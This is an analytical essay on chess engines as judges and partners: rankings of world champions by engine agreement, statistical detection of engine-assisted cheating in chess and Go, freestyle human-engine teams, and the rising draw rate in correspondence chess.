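
José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, came first with an average loss of 0.1008 pawns per move. Vladimir Kramnik followed with 0.1058, then Karpov with 0.1275 and Kasparov with 0.1292. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first champion, finished last with 0.2300.

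Capablanca was famous for simple, clear play, so Guid and Bratko tried to adjust for how complex each player's positions were. They called a position complex if Crafty kept changing its choice of best move as it searched deeper, and they gave more weight to changes where the new choice was much better than the runner-up. The champions made larger errors in positions that scored as complex, so the measure is at least somewhat related to human difficulty. When Guid and Bratko estimated how each champion would have done in equally complex positions, Kramnik moved ahead of Capablanca.

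Søren Riis, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London, thought it absurd to rank world champions by Crafty's evaluations, and compared the engine to a tone-deaf judge of composers. In *Computer analysis of world champions*, Riis (2006) pointed out that Crafty itself would top any such ranking, and that much stronger engines would score worse the less they resembled it. In one of his examples, Crafty marked Bobby Fischer down by 0.41 pawns for a rook sacrifice against Bent Larsen that was the only move leading to a clear win. In another, it marked Kasparov down by more than two pawns for a crushing bishop move against Nigel Short that was not among its top twenty moves.

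His deeper objection applies to strong engines too. Moves that all keep a theoretical draw differ only in how likely the opponent is to go wrong afterwards, and that likelihood depends on the opponent. So even nearly perfect engines might disagree about which champion was the greatest.

Other readers had complained that Crafty was too weak to judge players stronger than itself. Guid and Bratko answered them with some arithmetic, in a letter they sent independently of Riis's article. Let p be the share of positions in which a player finds the best move, q the engine's share, and n the number of inferior moves, each an equally likely mistake. The engine credits the player when both find the best move or when both make the same mistake, so the measured share is

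p × q + (1 − p)(1 − q) / n

Suppose three players find the best move in 90, 80 and 70 percent of positions, an engine finds it in 70 percent, and each position has ten inferior moves. Measured by agreement with the engine's choices, the players score 63.3, 56.6 and 49.9 percent. All three scores are far too low, but they rank the players correctly, and the third player gains no advantage from being about as strong as the engine.

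The argument assumes that the engine's mistakes are independent of the player's, and Riis's examples give reason to doubt that. If Kasparov steered games towards positions that Crafty handled badly, Crafty made more errors when analysing his moves than when analysing Capablanca's, and the ranking may be wrong. For example, if the engine finds the best move in only 60 percent of the positions that the first player likes to reach, his measured share falls to 54.4 percent and the weaker second player ranks above him.

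The matter therefore depended on evidence from other engines and search depths, which the Ljubljana group went on to collect. In 2008, Guid, Perez and Bratko checked how far the ranking held when Crafty searched less deeply, down to two half-moves. Guid and Bratko's *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* then added three stronger programs: Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3. The programs' evaluations of individual positions differed. At the same depth, ten engines gave evaluations between −0.35 and +0.20 for one position from a 1914 game between Emanuel Lasker and Capablanca. But for every program at every depth, the average results over thousands of positions put Capablanca ahead of a control group of other champions, and the control group ahead of Max Euwe and Steinitz.

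This answers the claim that Capablanca won only because he played like Crafty. It also shows that an engine can be weaker than the players it ranks and still separate the clear cases. But some results depended on the engine. Crafty ranked Karpov above Kasparov at all depths, while Rybka 3 reversed them, and Fischer did significantly better under Rybka 3 than under Crafty. Fischer and Kasparov were the two players whose moves Riis had used as examples. Many champions' scores were also close together, so the choice of engine could decide their order.

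The scores also depend on the engine that produces them. One reader calculated that Crafty's scores apparently implied it would win a pawn from Kasparov every eight moves, which he found ridiculous. Guid and Bratko agreed that this was a misreading, since the score measures distance from one engine's choices. They left open whether distance from an engine is the right way to compare players, and agreement among engines can't settle that question.

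### Match rates as evidence of cheating

A player who gets moves from an engine during a game will agree with it unusually often, so cheating investigators count how many of the player's moves match the engine's. This match rate is a poor guide by itself. Guid and Bratko found that even world champions chose the engine's first move far more often when it was much better than the second. An honest player whose game was full of forced replies will therefore have a high match rate.

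Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, developed the best-known way of correcting for this. He uses the engine's evaluations of the available moves to estimate how often an honest player with a given rating would match the engine in the same positions, then measures how far the actual count exceeds that estimate. If an honest player would match on 55 moves out of 100, give or take about 5, then 70 matches are three standard deviations above the estimate, which happens by luck about once in 740 such samples.

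Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares human-engine teams with engines playing alone. It reports the match rate and the average error per move. It also reports an error scaled to the evaluation, because people make larger errors once one side is ahead. Regan's engine rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players had. He argues that it can still detect differences in quality, much as someone can use a net to compare how many particles two bodies of water hold even if most of them slip through.

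An improbable score doesn't prove cheating, as Regan illustrates with golfers. A very good golfer has about one chance in 5,000 of a hole in one on a short hole, so if 10,000 of them take a shot, about two will succeed. Nobody should accuse those two of cheating. But if ten golfers had a suspicious mark on them beforehand, the chance that one of them would succeed is about 1 in 500, so a success would deserve an explanation. Regan concludes that statistics "can only be supporting evidence of cheating", in cases where there is some other concrete sign of it, in a passage quoted by a contributor to *Decision* (2018), a Go forum thread.

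At a tournament in Dubai in 2015, an opponent complained that the Georgian champion, Gaioz Nigalidze, kept visiting the toilet, and a search of a cubicle turned up a hidden phone. Nigalidze received a three-year ban, as Edmonds reports. Such a search is usually not possible when games are played online.

A Go teacher who reviewed students' games for an online school noticed that people who judge suspicious games by eye tend to underestimate the chance that a player had help. They usually check the game with an engine of their own, and once they have seen its choices, those moves look natural. Spectators who jeer at a grandmaster for missing a move make a similar mistake, because they too have seen the engine's answer and can no longer tell how hard it was to find.

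The best-documented dispute over match rates in Go began in an online team championship on the server Pandanet. After a protest about a game between Carlo Metta of Italy and Reem Ben David of Israel, the referee ruled in March 2018 that Metta had used the Go engine Leela. Pandanet's *Decision* (2018) forfeited his games from that season and banned him through the end of the next.

The league's manager, Jonas Egeberg, explained the evidence in *Decision*. His group looked at moves 50 to 150 and counted a move as similar if it was among Leela's top three and within five percentage points of its first choice. In several of Metta's games at a physical board, 70 to 80 percent of the moves were similar. In the game against Israel, 98 percent were, which contributors to the thread took to mean 49 of his 50 moves.

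How unusual 49 out of 50 is depends on what an honest player would score in that particular game. The contributors calculated the chance of exactly 49 similar moves, treating each move as independent. It is about 1 in 2.5 million for a player who normally scores 70 percent, and about 1 in 5,600 for one who normally scores 80 percent. But when one contributor ran part of his own game through Leela, his opponent scored 89 percent. At that rate the chance is nearly 2 percent, so one such result among the 60 games in the first three rounds would not be surprising.

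Another objection was that the investigators had picked this game because somebody had already noticed its resemblance to the engine's play, which made the match weaker evidence than it would have been in a game chosen at random. One contributor asked why they had examined only moves 50 to 150, and another why they had left out Metta's other online games from that season. The moves were mostly ordinary, and players who train with an engine learn to choose its moves without help during the game. A broad criterion such as the top three choices makes all of these problems worse, because it includes many moves that a good player would find anyway.

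Metta's team appealed, and in May 2018 the appeals commission reversed the decision and cleared him. Pandanet's *Decision on the Italian Appeal* accepts that the referee acted in good faith, but finds that the appeal had exposed weaknesses in the analysis and that nobody had proved a breach of the rules. The commission thought that outside help in an internet game was hard, if not impossible, to prove with the available tools. It advised the European Go Federation to make stricter rules for online tournaments, for example by having players record themselves on camera during the game.

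## Human and engine teams, and what the human added

Some tournaments openly allow the kind of help that the referee suspected in Metta's games. Kasparov proposed this format, which he called Advanced Chess, and tried it in a six-game match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. Each player had a PC beside the board with an engine and a database of a few million games. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls that he no longer had to worry about tactical blunders and could concentrate on planning. Topalov had the same protection, and they drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten him 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier.

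Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games are too few to establish that, but Kramnik noticed the same effect. He said in 2002 that he could normally beat a player rated 2600 without great difficulty, but that it was "already not so easy" when both had a computer. The writer Gwern Branwen quotes him in *Miscellaneous*, a collection of notes that includes a long file on this kind of chess.

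León could not show whether a player with an engine is stronger than the engine alone, because no engine played there on its own. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, separates that question from whether the engine helps the player. Topalov almost certainly played better with a computer than without one. Synergy, the review's term for a team adding something of its own, would also require the team to outperform the engine alone. Researchers therefore need results for the person, the engine and the team.

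### Two amateurs from New Hampshire

Engines did enter the freestyle tournaments that followed. From 2005 to 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi and the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele* (CSS) sponsored eight of them online, known as the PAL/CSS events. Entrants could consult any engines, databases, books or friends, or leave an engine to play unattended. Each side had 60 to 90 minutes per game, plus 15 to 30 seconds per move.

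At the first event, in June 2005, the special-purpose chess computer Hydra failed to reach the quarter-finals. Three of the four semi-finalists were grandmasters with computers. The fourth, a team called ZackS, won the final 2½–1½ against the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with a colleague rated above 2600. ZackS turned out to be Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their US ratings as 1685 and 1398, which are ordinary for club players. Many people suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping them, but he denied it.

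The winners explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary computers, mostly running the commercial engines Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. For each move they picked a few candidates, usually no more than three, based on their own experience or on agreement between the engines. They each explored different candidates, and when one of them found a strong continuation, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations.

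Stephen had also tested the opening of the third game against Dobrov in hundreds of online engine games. On move 16 he played a pawn advance he had found in a correspondence game, in a position listed as fine for Black in the opening books. Thanks to the bonus seconds, ZackS now had two minutes more than at the start, while Dobrov had used about six minutes. On move 23 nearly every engine recommended a quiet pawn move. ZackS moved the queen first, to lure Black's queen to a worse square, and played the pawn move a turn later. They won the game, and a draw in the next one gave them the title.

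Kasparov drew a broad lesson about how people work with machines. In his account, weak players with machines and a better process had beaten a powerful computer playing alone and, more remarkably, strong players with machines and a worse process.

This single tournament is weak evidence for such a general claim. One point over four games decided the final, and by their own account Cramton and Stephen probably had a losing position in one game of an earlier match. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) lists ZackS as 54th out of 112 at the sixth event, with 4 points from 8 games. Kramnik's remark also suggests a simpler explanation. If computers even out the differences between players, amateurs will sometimes win an event like this without having a better process than anyone else.

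Anson Williams, a telecommunications engineer in London who put his own strength at 1700 or 1800, is a better example for Kasparov's case. Over four freestyle tournaments, his team won 23 games, drew 27 and lost one, according to *Average Is Over* (2013), a book on work and automation by the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen may have picked a period when the team did unusually well. Williams finished 83rd at the sixth PAL/CSS event and won the seventh later the same year, so short tournaments clearly involved plenty of luck, but luck alone can't plausibly explain 23 wins against one loss.

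Chess skill helped surprisingly little. None of the grandmasters at the sixth event scored the 5½ points out of 8 needed to qualify for the final. Nakamura also did poorly in freestyle, which Cowen blames on his trusting the programs too little. Nakamura had boasted that his brain was "better than Rybka on six out of seven days of the week", when Rybka was the leading engine.

### What people did for their engines

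The human partner's first job was to choose the opening. An unattended engine plays whatever its opening book contains, and an opponent can prepare for that. Alvin Alcala did so at the Freestyle Battle, a 30-player tournament in 2014. According to *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*, Akhtar, an engine playing automatically, had just lost a game with the French Defence. Alcala aimed for the same opening against Akhtar and chose an early pawn advance that he thought gave better winning chances against engines.

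Once the game left the prepared moves, teams compared engines. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports a survey in which 21 entrants named the engines they used. Eighteen used Stockfish, 14 Houdini and 12 Komodo. Teams looked more closely where the engines disagreed, and used their experience with each program to help decide which to believe. ZackS, for example, considered knowing how each engine evaluated certain types of position one of their main strengths.

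People also decided what the engines should spend their time on. In a game between two teams at the Freestyle Battle, Erdogan Günes missed a win that he could have found by directing his engines this way. Playing Black, he could have continued his attack with a queen check, but several engines scored it at or near 0.00, so he allowed a trade of queens and the game reached a level ending. The check wins, but only through a rook sacrifice whose benefit appears about ten moves later.

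In tests of the position in Nickel's report, Houdini 4 took 80 minutes to evaluate the check as even slightly better for Black, and Stockfish took three minutes to find it. But when the tester entered the check and the next three turns by hand, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute. A player who suspects that an attack is dangerous can therefore greatly shorten the engine's search by entering the first few moves of the attack. Günes spent three and a half minutes on his move and, in Nickel's view, trusted his engines too much.

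Some teams knew which types of position engines handled badly, so they could tell in advance when overruling the engine was likely to help. In a 2007 group interview, Nick Carlin, a leading freestyle player, gave the example of certain rook endings. Engines would push a pawn to the seventh rank and draw, when they could have won by leaving it on the sixth and bringing up the king.

Human partners also harmed their teams. They lost time entering moves, while an unattended engine accumulated bonus seconds and calculated during the opponent's turns. Juan Molina, who came sixth at the Freestyle Battle, reviewed the tournament's mistakes in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (2014) and found five games in which a blunder clearly changed the result. In three of them, someone had slipped with the mouse or entered the wrong move.

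### Regan's comparison

Tournament results depend on hardware, preparation and luck as well as the person's contribution, so Regan compared the moves themselves. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* covers 850 performances from the PAL/CSS events, each with at least 100 moves. Regan compared them with 849 performances by engines alone in the same years. International computer championships supplied 425 of the engine performances. The other 424 came from CEGT, a project that runs long matches between engines, which he cut into ten-game segments. He evaluated every move with Stockfish 4, searching 19 half-moves deep.

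He then ranked all the performances together. Because the two groups were almost the same size, equally good play should have given each about half of the top places. By match rate, freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. But they took slightly less than half of the top places by average error, whether measured in plain pawns or scaled to the evaluation. CEGT engines did very well on both error measures, much better than the engines in the championships.

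Match rate and average error can disagree because the match rate ignores how much worse a different move is. Suppose a team matches the judge on 62 moves out of 100 and loses an average of 0.10 pawns on each of the other 38. Its average error is 3.8/100, or 0.038 pawns per move. An engine that matches on only 56 moves but loses an average of 0.08 pawns on each of the other 44 has a lower average error, about 0.035. A single mouse slip that loses three pawns would lower the team's match rate by only one percentage point but nearly double its average error.

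The choice of engine to judge the moves also matters. Regan's earlier version of the study used Rybka 3, and many of the freestyle teams had played with older versions of Rybka. That invited the objection Riis had raised against Crafty, that a judging engine favours players whose moves are most like its own. Regan switched to Stockfish 4 partly for this reason. It came out in 2013, and only its ancestor Glaurung existed at the time of the tournaments.

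The switch removes the most direct bias, but probably not all of it. Teams that compared several engines often played the move they all recommended, and a later engine is likely to recommend it too. That would raise the match rate even in positions where several moves were equally good. The opposite bias is also possible. If the later engine has the same weakness in rook endings, it would mark a team down for following Carlin's advice.

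A list of top performances also shows only the best results, so a group with more varied results can fill it without being better on average. Regan and his colleagues dealt with this in 2014 by estimating a rating for each group as a whole from the quality of its moves. *Miscellaneous* reproduces figures that put the freestyle teams at 3106 and the CEGT engines of 2007 and 2008 at 2985. Under the Elo formula, a side rated 121 points higher is expected to score about 67 percent in a match.

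That agrees fairly well with what leading freestylers believed at the time. In 2007 the interviewer asked them how a good team would do against the newest Rybka running alone on their strongest machine. Most guessed between 60 and 80 percent. The lowest guess was 53 percent, from Jochen Rindfleisch, who thought only the best teams, or perhaps the luckiest, outperformed a well-adjusted engine.

The teams probably played better than engines alone on comparable computers, but more computing power could make up for the lack of a human. At the sixth PAL/CSS event, about half the entrants let their engines play automatically, as did five of the ten finalists. Rybka, running unattended on 32 processors, took first place in the qualifying stage.

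### Cowen's claim and the turning point

Cowen used freestyle chess as a model for the future of work. *Average Is Over* concludes that human-computer teams are the best and that the person running the machine need not be an expert in the task. He added that a human partner below a certain skill level makes the team worse than the machine alone. The book also reports that leading freestyle players feared the next generation of programs would match them.

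In November 2013 Cowen wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that this might already have happened. His post, *What are humans still good for?*, relies on a discussion in an online forum for Rybka users. Some of them thought that people no longer added anything in games with 90 minutes per player, but still helped when players had a day for each move.

Cowen asked which of the ways a person could help an engine would survive. As engines improve, they need less guidance on where to search and how to use their time, and their opening books become harder to exploit. He thought comparing engines would remain useful for longer, but people would have to look deeper to find a serious disagreement between them. People would also find it harder to decide which engine to trust, because they would need to know each program's faults. His reasoning is plausible, but a forum thread is weak evidence that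 the turning point had arrived.

The Freestyle Battle provided a better test a few months later, from February to April 2014. Each player had 90 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. Before each round, entrants could choose whether to play themselves or leave the game to an engine. Williams's team won, according to The Week in Chess's *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014), and Alcala came second.

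After 18 of the 29 rounds, human-engine teams had won 24 games against unattended engines, lost 13 and drawn 59, for a score of 53½–42½. The final score was 82–70, so the teams built almost their entire lead in the first 18 rounds and scored only 28½–27½ after that.

A lead of 82–70 is modest evidence that people still helped. If the two sides had been equally strong and had drawn as often as they did in the first 18 rounds, luck would have produced a gap at least that large in about one tournament in nine. The teams also had White in 54 of the first 96 games, and they scored 20 of their 24 wins with White. Hardware also mattered. A private engine running on two large machines in Abu Dhabi played 30 of those 96 games and scored exactly half the points, with 4 wins, 22 draws and 4 losses, so the teams' whole advantage came against engines on ordinary computers.

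Later events don't settle whether the human added anything. In 2015 the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, assisted by a 2008 version of Rybka, drew one game and lost three against Stockfish 5. Judging by the ratings, Rybka alone would have scored almost the same, so he apparently added nothing, but he had little experience with engine-assisted chess. In an Internet Chess Club tournament that October, 25 of the 28 games were drawn. The human-engine team Alcala finished first with one win and six draws, but another human-engine team finished last.

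Results looked better for the teams in the 2015 weekend tournaments on the InfinityChess site. By Branwen's count, teams won 8 of 70 games, while unattended engines won 8 of 140. That is twice the rate, but eight wins are too few to estimate a rate well.

By the mid-2010s, the human contribution in games lasting a few hours had shrunk so much that a better computer or a few mouse slips could outweigh it. The evidence for that decline is good, but the evidence that the contribution reached zero by any particular year is weak, because none of these events pitted skilled teams against the same engines playing alone on the same hardware for long enough.

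### Better than any person, or beyond any person's help

Branwen calls a machine superhuman when it outperforms every unaided person, and ultrahuman when no person can improve its results by working with it. Between these two milestones, the machine easily beats the expert but still plays better with the expert's help. Chess engines entered this period around the time of Deep Blue.

Arithmetic went through the same stages. Calculating machines became faster and more accurate than people long before they replaced the clerks, known as computers, who did calculations for a living. The clerks still had to organise long calculations and check that the answers made sense. Once programmable machines could also do that work, the occupation disappeared. The workers gained most during the superhuman stage, when the machines made them more productive but could not yet replace them.

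Branwen also estimated when that stage ended in chess, with results ranging from 2011 to 2021. Some of the calculations are shaky. In one, a misplaced bracket gives the teams a lead of 52 rating points at the Freestyle Battle, leading to a projection that engines would catch up in late 2016. Under the Elo formula, the score of 82–70 gives a lead of about 27 points, which would move the projected date to about 2015.

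Another estimate extends separate trend lines for teams and engines until they cross in 2013. This treats the two as improving independently, but a team can switch to a new engine as soon as it comes out and can play the engine's first choice on every move. With equal hardware, a careful team should therefore not fall far behind its own engine. Its advantage should shrink towards zero, which makes the exact end of the superhuman stage very hard to observe.

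A simulation suggests that even a much weaker partner can be useful. Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, combined Leela with Maia, a network trained to imitate human moves, and added a third component that chose which of them moved. In principle, the pair could play much better than Leela alone. The gain depended on choosing when to play the weaker partner's move, and a network trained for that task made the choice better than a chess expert. These results support the freestylers' belief that they had relative advantages over a superhuman program, but they also suggest that a machine could take over choosing between partners.

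An engine can also be ultrahuman at one speed of play and not at another. In 2013, Cowen thought it clear that nobody could improve an engine's play in games of 30 or 60 seconds, because a person had no time to do anything but interfere. With a day for each move, a person could still use several engines to explore a doubtful position and investigate where their results differed.

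## Correspondence chess when both sides use engines

The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) runs its tournaments on a web server, and the standard limit is 50 days for every ten moves. Days beyond the twentieth on any one move count double, and players can stop their clocks for up to 45 days of leave a year. The world championship has three qualifying stages. The finalists, normally 17, then play one another simultaneously, so each has 16 games in progress. A final takes two years or more.

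Under the rules of the ICCF (2026), players "must decide their own moves", but they may first consult engines, databases, books and tablebases. In individual events, they may not consult other people. The Correspondence Chess League of America's *rules of play* allow engines in "Advanced" games and forbid them in "Traditional" ones. Unlike the freestyle tournaments, ICCF events have no separate class for unattended engines, so their results compare people who have access to engines with each other.

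### A player's working routine

Jon Edwards, a retired university administrator from New Jersey, won the 32nd world championship, which ran from 2020 to 2022. *GM Jon Edwards* (Carter, 2022), an interview that includes his notes on one game, describes how he prepared. He played through every game his opponents had played and worked out where his games against them were likely to go. He looked for the shortest safe route to a draw with Black, and drew all eight of those games without trouble. With White, he chose openings that keep most of the pieces on the board and the pawns locked in place, because a long forced sequence would have given his opponent's engine a clear path to equality.

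During play, Jon Edwards searched databases for games with the same pawn structure to see which plans had worked. He also ran long engine searches on two servers that could evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023), he calls the computer a tool for testing ideas rather than finding them. When several moves had almost the same evaluation, he saw no reason to take the engine's first choice and followed his own plan instead.

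Wolff Morrow, a former US correspondence champion, worked with far less equipment. He told Nastasio (2018), in *Talking modern correspondence chess*, that he was still using his computer from 2008. He kept a notepad of candidate moves sorted by piece. He played out the engine's suggestions, went back to look for alternatives, and made the engine examine moves that neither he nor the engine had considered. Morrow thought a player could reach a fairly decent rating by copying the engine's moves, but could not reach the top that way.

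The fifty-move rule still applies while eight or more pieces are on the board. Once seven or fewer remain, either player can claim the tablebase result, and the server checks the claim.

### From twelve wins to one

Hans Berliner, an American computer scientist, won the fifth championship with twelve wins, four draws and no losses. His three-point lead over the field was the largest in the event's history, according to Albert Silver's *Jon Edwards wins the 32nd World Correspondence Championship* (2022). As late as 1996, Jon Edwards won a North American invitational with nine more wins than losses. He later checked his old games with modern engines and found serious errors in almost all of them.

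According to the CCLA, players drew 36 percent of the games in the final that began in 1996, 54 percent in the one that began in 1999, and 68 percent in the one that began in 2003. Engines overtook the best human players during those years. Winning scores also fell, as ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final* show for two of the later events.

| Final | Years | Games drawn | Winning score out of 16 |
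|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–68 | 37% | 14 |
| 24th | 2009–12 | 74% | 11 |
| 29th | 2015–18 | 90% | 9½ |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 88% | 9 |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 93% | 8½ |

Edwards won the 32nd final with two wins and 14 draws. He won one game because Miroslav Michálek entered the wrong move on the server and lost a piece. The other win was against Steffen Bock, who lost 13 of his 16 games. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) concludes that Bock forfeited nearly all of those 13, since the games stopped abruptly in satisfactory positions.

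Four players tied for first place with 9 points. The tie-break adds up the final scores of the opponents a player beat, plus half the scores of those the player drew with. Edwards had 68.25 and the other three had 68. All four had beaten Bock, so the difference came from their second win. Edwards beat Michálek, who finished with 8 points, while the other three beat players who finished with 7½. Michálek's slip therefore gave Edwards the half point he needed to tie for first and the quarter point that won him the tie-break.

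According to the forum post *32nd iccf wc statistics*, 116 of the 120 games that didn't involve Bock were draws. The Spectator counts only one of the other four as a normal win, Sergey Osipov's against Thomas Schwetlick.

Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, gives the official result of the 33rd final as 126 draws and ten wins, all ten awarded because a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov, died suddenly. Some forum counts leave those ten out and list no decisive games. The ten opponents still playing Dronov each received a full point and shared the title. The other six, who had already drawn with him, also drew all their other games and missed the title by half a point. Since January 2026, adjudicators have normally decided a dead player's unfinished games in individual events.

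The 34th final began in December 2024 with only 15 players, because the ICCF could not find 17 who had qualified and wanted to play. In August 2026, the *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) stated that 54 percent of the games, or about 57 of 105, had finished, all of them drawn. Quiet draws tend to finish early, so a win is somewhat more likely among the games still in progress.

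Draws are also common outside the finals. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) puts the share of draws at about 98 percent in many tournaments. ChessBase's *Correspondence Chess* (2015) gave 80 to 90 percent for the top events.

People still want to play correspondence chess. The 2026 world championship preliminaries started with 221 players, up 23 percent from 180 the year before. But fewer people are entering the tournaments in which players earn results towards a title. These drew 1,000 entrants in 2025, down from 1,086, and 406 in the first half of 2026, down from 504 in the same months of 2025. The ICCF has postponed its next final until 2027, hoping to fill all 17 places.

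### Where Edwards went his own way

Edwards believes that people still contribute, and he published several of his games to show how. One of them, in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), was against Carlos Cruzado Dueñas. After 20 moves they reached a position discussed in a 2014 opening book, which gave only one continuation for White, castling. Engines of the time also favoured castling, because it leads to an ending in which White is a pawn ahead.

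That ending is nevertheless a draw. Each side has a queen and a bishop, and the bishops are on opposite colours. Black can block White's extra pawn from the dark squares, which White's bishop cannot attack. The engine evaluations counted the extra pawn in White's favour but did not account for the blockade.

Edwards offered a trade of rooks instead. When Black accepted, White recaptured with a pawn that no black pawn could stop from advancing. Four moves later the two sides had equal material, so anyone counting pawns would have preferred castling. The players traded queens on move 32, leaving each side with a rook and a bishop. White's king then advanced into Black's position, and Black resigned on move 77. Edwards says the win was outside the engines' horizon, meaning it came too many moves later for their search to find.

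Edwards beat Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, with another move that engines had rejected. On move 12 he played a bishop move that appears to lose a knight, and for days his computer's analysis showed the knight being lost. When he entered the following moves himself, up to a bishop sacrifice on move 16, the engine evaluated the position as winning for White. Günes could have found the win he missed at the Freestyle Battle in the same way. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, reached the same position as Edwards soon afterwards and played a different move.

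These are good examples of a person gaining by overruling an engine, but Edwards picked them himself and both are old. He played Lobanov in 2017, three years before Stockfish had a neural network. Edwards writes that the new engines have changed everything, and that people's main remaining hope may be slow manoeuvring behind fixed pawns.

Edwards's example of such manoeuvring is a 119-move draw with Osipov in the 32nd final. By move 29 the pawns were largely locked, and Edwards had induced Black to push the pawn on the left edge of the board to a square where White could attack it. He planned to aim his knight, bishop and queen at that pawn to force Black to defend it by advancing the pawn next to it. He then wanted to drive this second pawn forward two more squares, where it could no longer disturb White. White's king could then shelter on that side while both rooks and a pawn broke through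 on the other.

The engines evaluated every reasonable move at about +0.30. The plan needed dozens of quiet moves from each side. Even a search 50 half-moves deep reaches only 25 moves ahead, along a few narrow branches, so Edwards couldn't use it to find which moves served the plan. But when he set up the position he was aiming for, the engine evaluated it as winning. He repeatedly used the engine this way to compare different placements of his pieces.

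The fifty-move rule then became a problem for Edwards, who tracked the count on a whiteboard. Black had made the last pawn move on move 33. Black finally advanced the second pawn on move 71, restarting the count after 37 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Edwards believed he could force the pawn forward again, but not within fifty moves, and there were far too many pieces on the board for a tablebase claim. So he traded one pair of pawns and advanced a centre pawn to a protected square, past every black pawn that could have stopped it. Edwards gave this explanation in 2023. In his notes for Carter the year before, he wrote that a very tempting tactic had come up. Osipov held the position, and they agreed a draw with White a pawn ahead.

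Edwards spent thousands of hours on this game and averaged five days a move. Osipov answered nearly every move within a day.

Edwards calls the engine evaluations in part of this game "simply worthless". They were worthless for choosing the move that fitted his plan, but they predicted the result well, since a score of +0.30 between two engines nearly always ends in a draw. Nobody has shown that White ever had a win, and Edwards says he is still looking for one. He had a reason to choose between moves that the engine scored equally, which the engine could not provide, but the game still ended in a draw.

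### What a long run of draws can show

In the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating*, one contributor concludes from the draws that people no longer matter in engine-assisted play. According to the thread, the 2024 Candidates, the stage before the final, had 136 draws and one decisive game, which was decided by a blunder that was not among the engine's top five moves. In a qualifying game also discussed there, Black lost after recapturing a knight with the wrong piece, though even the weak engine that runs in a browser on Lichess finds the right capture at once. If most of the losses that still occur are like these, people now affect the results mainly by making mistakes that their engines would have avoided.

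This is a reasonable reading of the losses, but the draws are much weaker evidence of what people add. White's starting advantage is too small to win against good defence, so even a much better player needs the opponent to make a losing mistake. If opponents hardly ever make one, the better player draws too, and the difference in skill may not show in the results.

Suppose one team makes a losing mistake in 2 percent of its games and a more careful team in 1 percent. When the two meet, 97 games in 100 are drawn and the careful team scores 50.5 percent. They would have to play about 1,200 games before its lead reached two standard deviations, a common minimum for ruling out luck. A world championship final has 136 games in total, and any two players meet only once.

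The 33rd final is consistent with both this picture and the claim that people add nothing. Even if 2.4 percent of such games are decisive in the long run, a streak of 126 draws will happen about one time in twenty. Ratings have the same problem. In *Congress proposal 2021-033 Develop a Bespoke Rating System for ICCF*, Lockwood (2021) argued that the old rating system no longer suited correspondence chess, partly because powerful engines had produced so many draws.

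The many draws do not prove that people add nothing, since the same reasoning would imply that better computers add nothing, and hardly anyone doubts that an engine plays better on a faster computer. Edwards attributes the Russian team's poor finish in the correspondence Olympiad mainly to sanctions that kept its players from getting powerful machines. Yet three Russians were among the ten players who shared the 33rd title.

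Nobody has proved that chess is a draw, and *The future of chess* (2023), a report on that year's ICCF congress, lists the question as open. This is a weak point in the argument from closeness to a draw, but the argument only requires that strong players with engines rarely lose from the normal starting position, which is clearly true. In 2018 Morrow predicted that within 25 years a cautious player with the strongest engine would effectively play perfect chess. Seven years later, the 33rd final ended without a single normal loss.

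People now add almost nothing to the results of top correspondence games under the usual rules. They may still improve the moves, as Morrow and Edwards believe, in ways that can't be seen in the results. That possibility matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether a person can still find anything the engine missed, though much less to a player who only wants to avoid losing.

### Rules that would let skill show

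Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist from Slovenia, has devised a scoring system that distinguishes between kinds of draws. A win counts 5–0, while a draw counts 3–1 if one player has more material at the end and 2–2 if neither does. The system's first test in a high-class correspondence tournament, which uses these scores as a tie-break, started on the ICCF server on 15 November 2025. The tournament has 78 games and 13 players, ten of them correspondence grandmasters. Nickel, who helped prepare it, expected to wait months for the first results, and none appear to be public yet.

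Edwards was a pawn ahead when he drew with Osipov, so he would apparently have scored 3–1 under this system. A reader of Nickel's article objects that extra material often doesn't mean better winning chances, and that players will stop making sacrifices if they then lose points for a draw. Rutar expects livelier play, because a 2–2 draw would be a success for Black, and White would have to avoid lifeless openings. The graded scores should separate players who now finish level, but partly by how well they hold on to an extra pawn, which is only part of playing well.

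Other experiments make the game harder to draw. Uski's forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025) discusses a new ICCF tournament that starts from deliberately unbalanced openings, as engine championships do. Harvey Williamson, one of its players, looks forward to an event in which nearly all the games will be decisive. In 2022, Nigel Robson, an English correspondence grandmaster, tried a rule under which Black could not castle kingside but won if the game was drawn. Robson wrote in Kaan's thread, *The 100 pct draw problem in ICCF (top) correspondence chess*, that the results seemed likely to reflect the players' relative strength. He had played only a few games by then, and a stronger player may just have a stronger computer.

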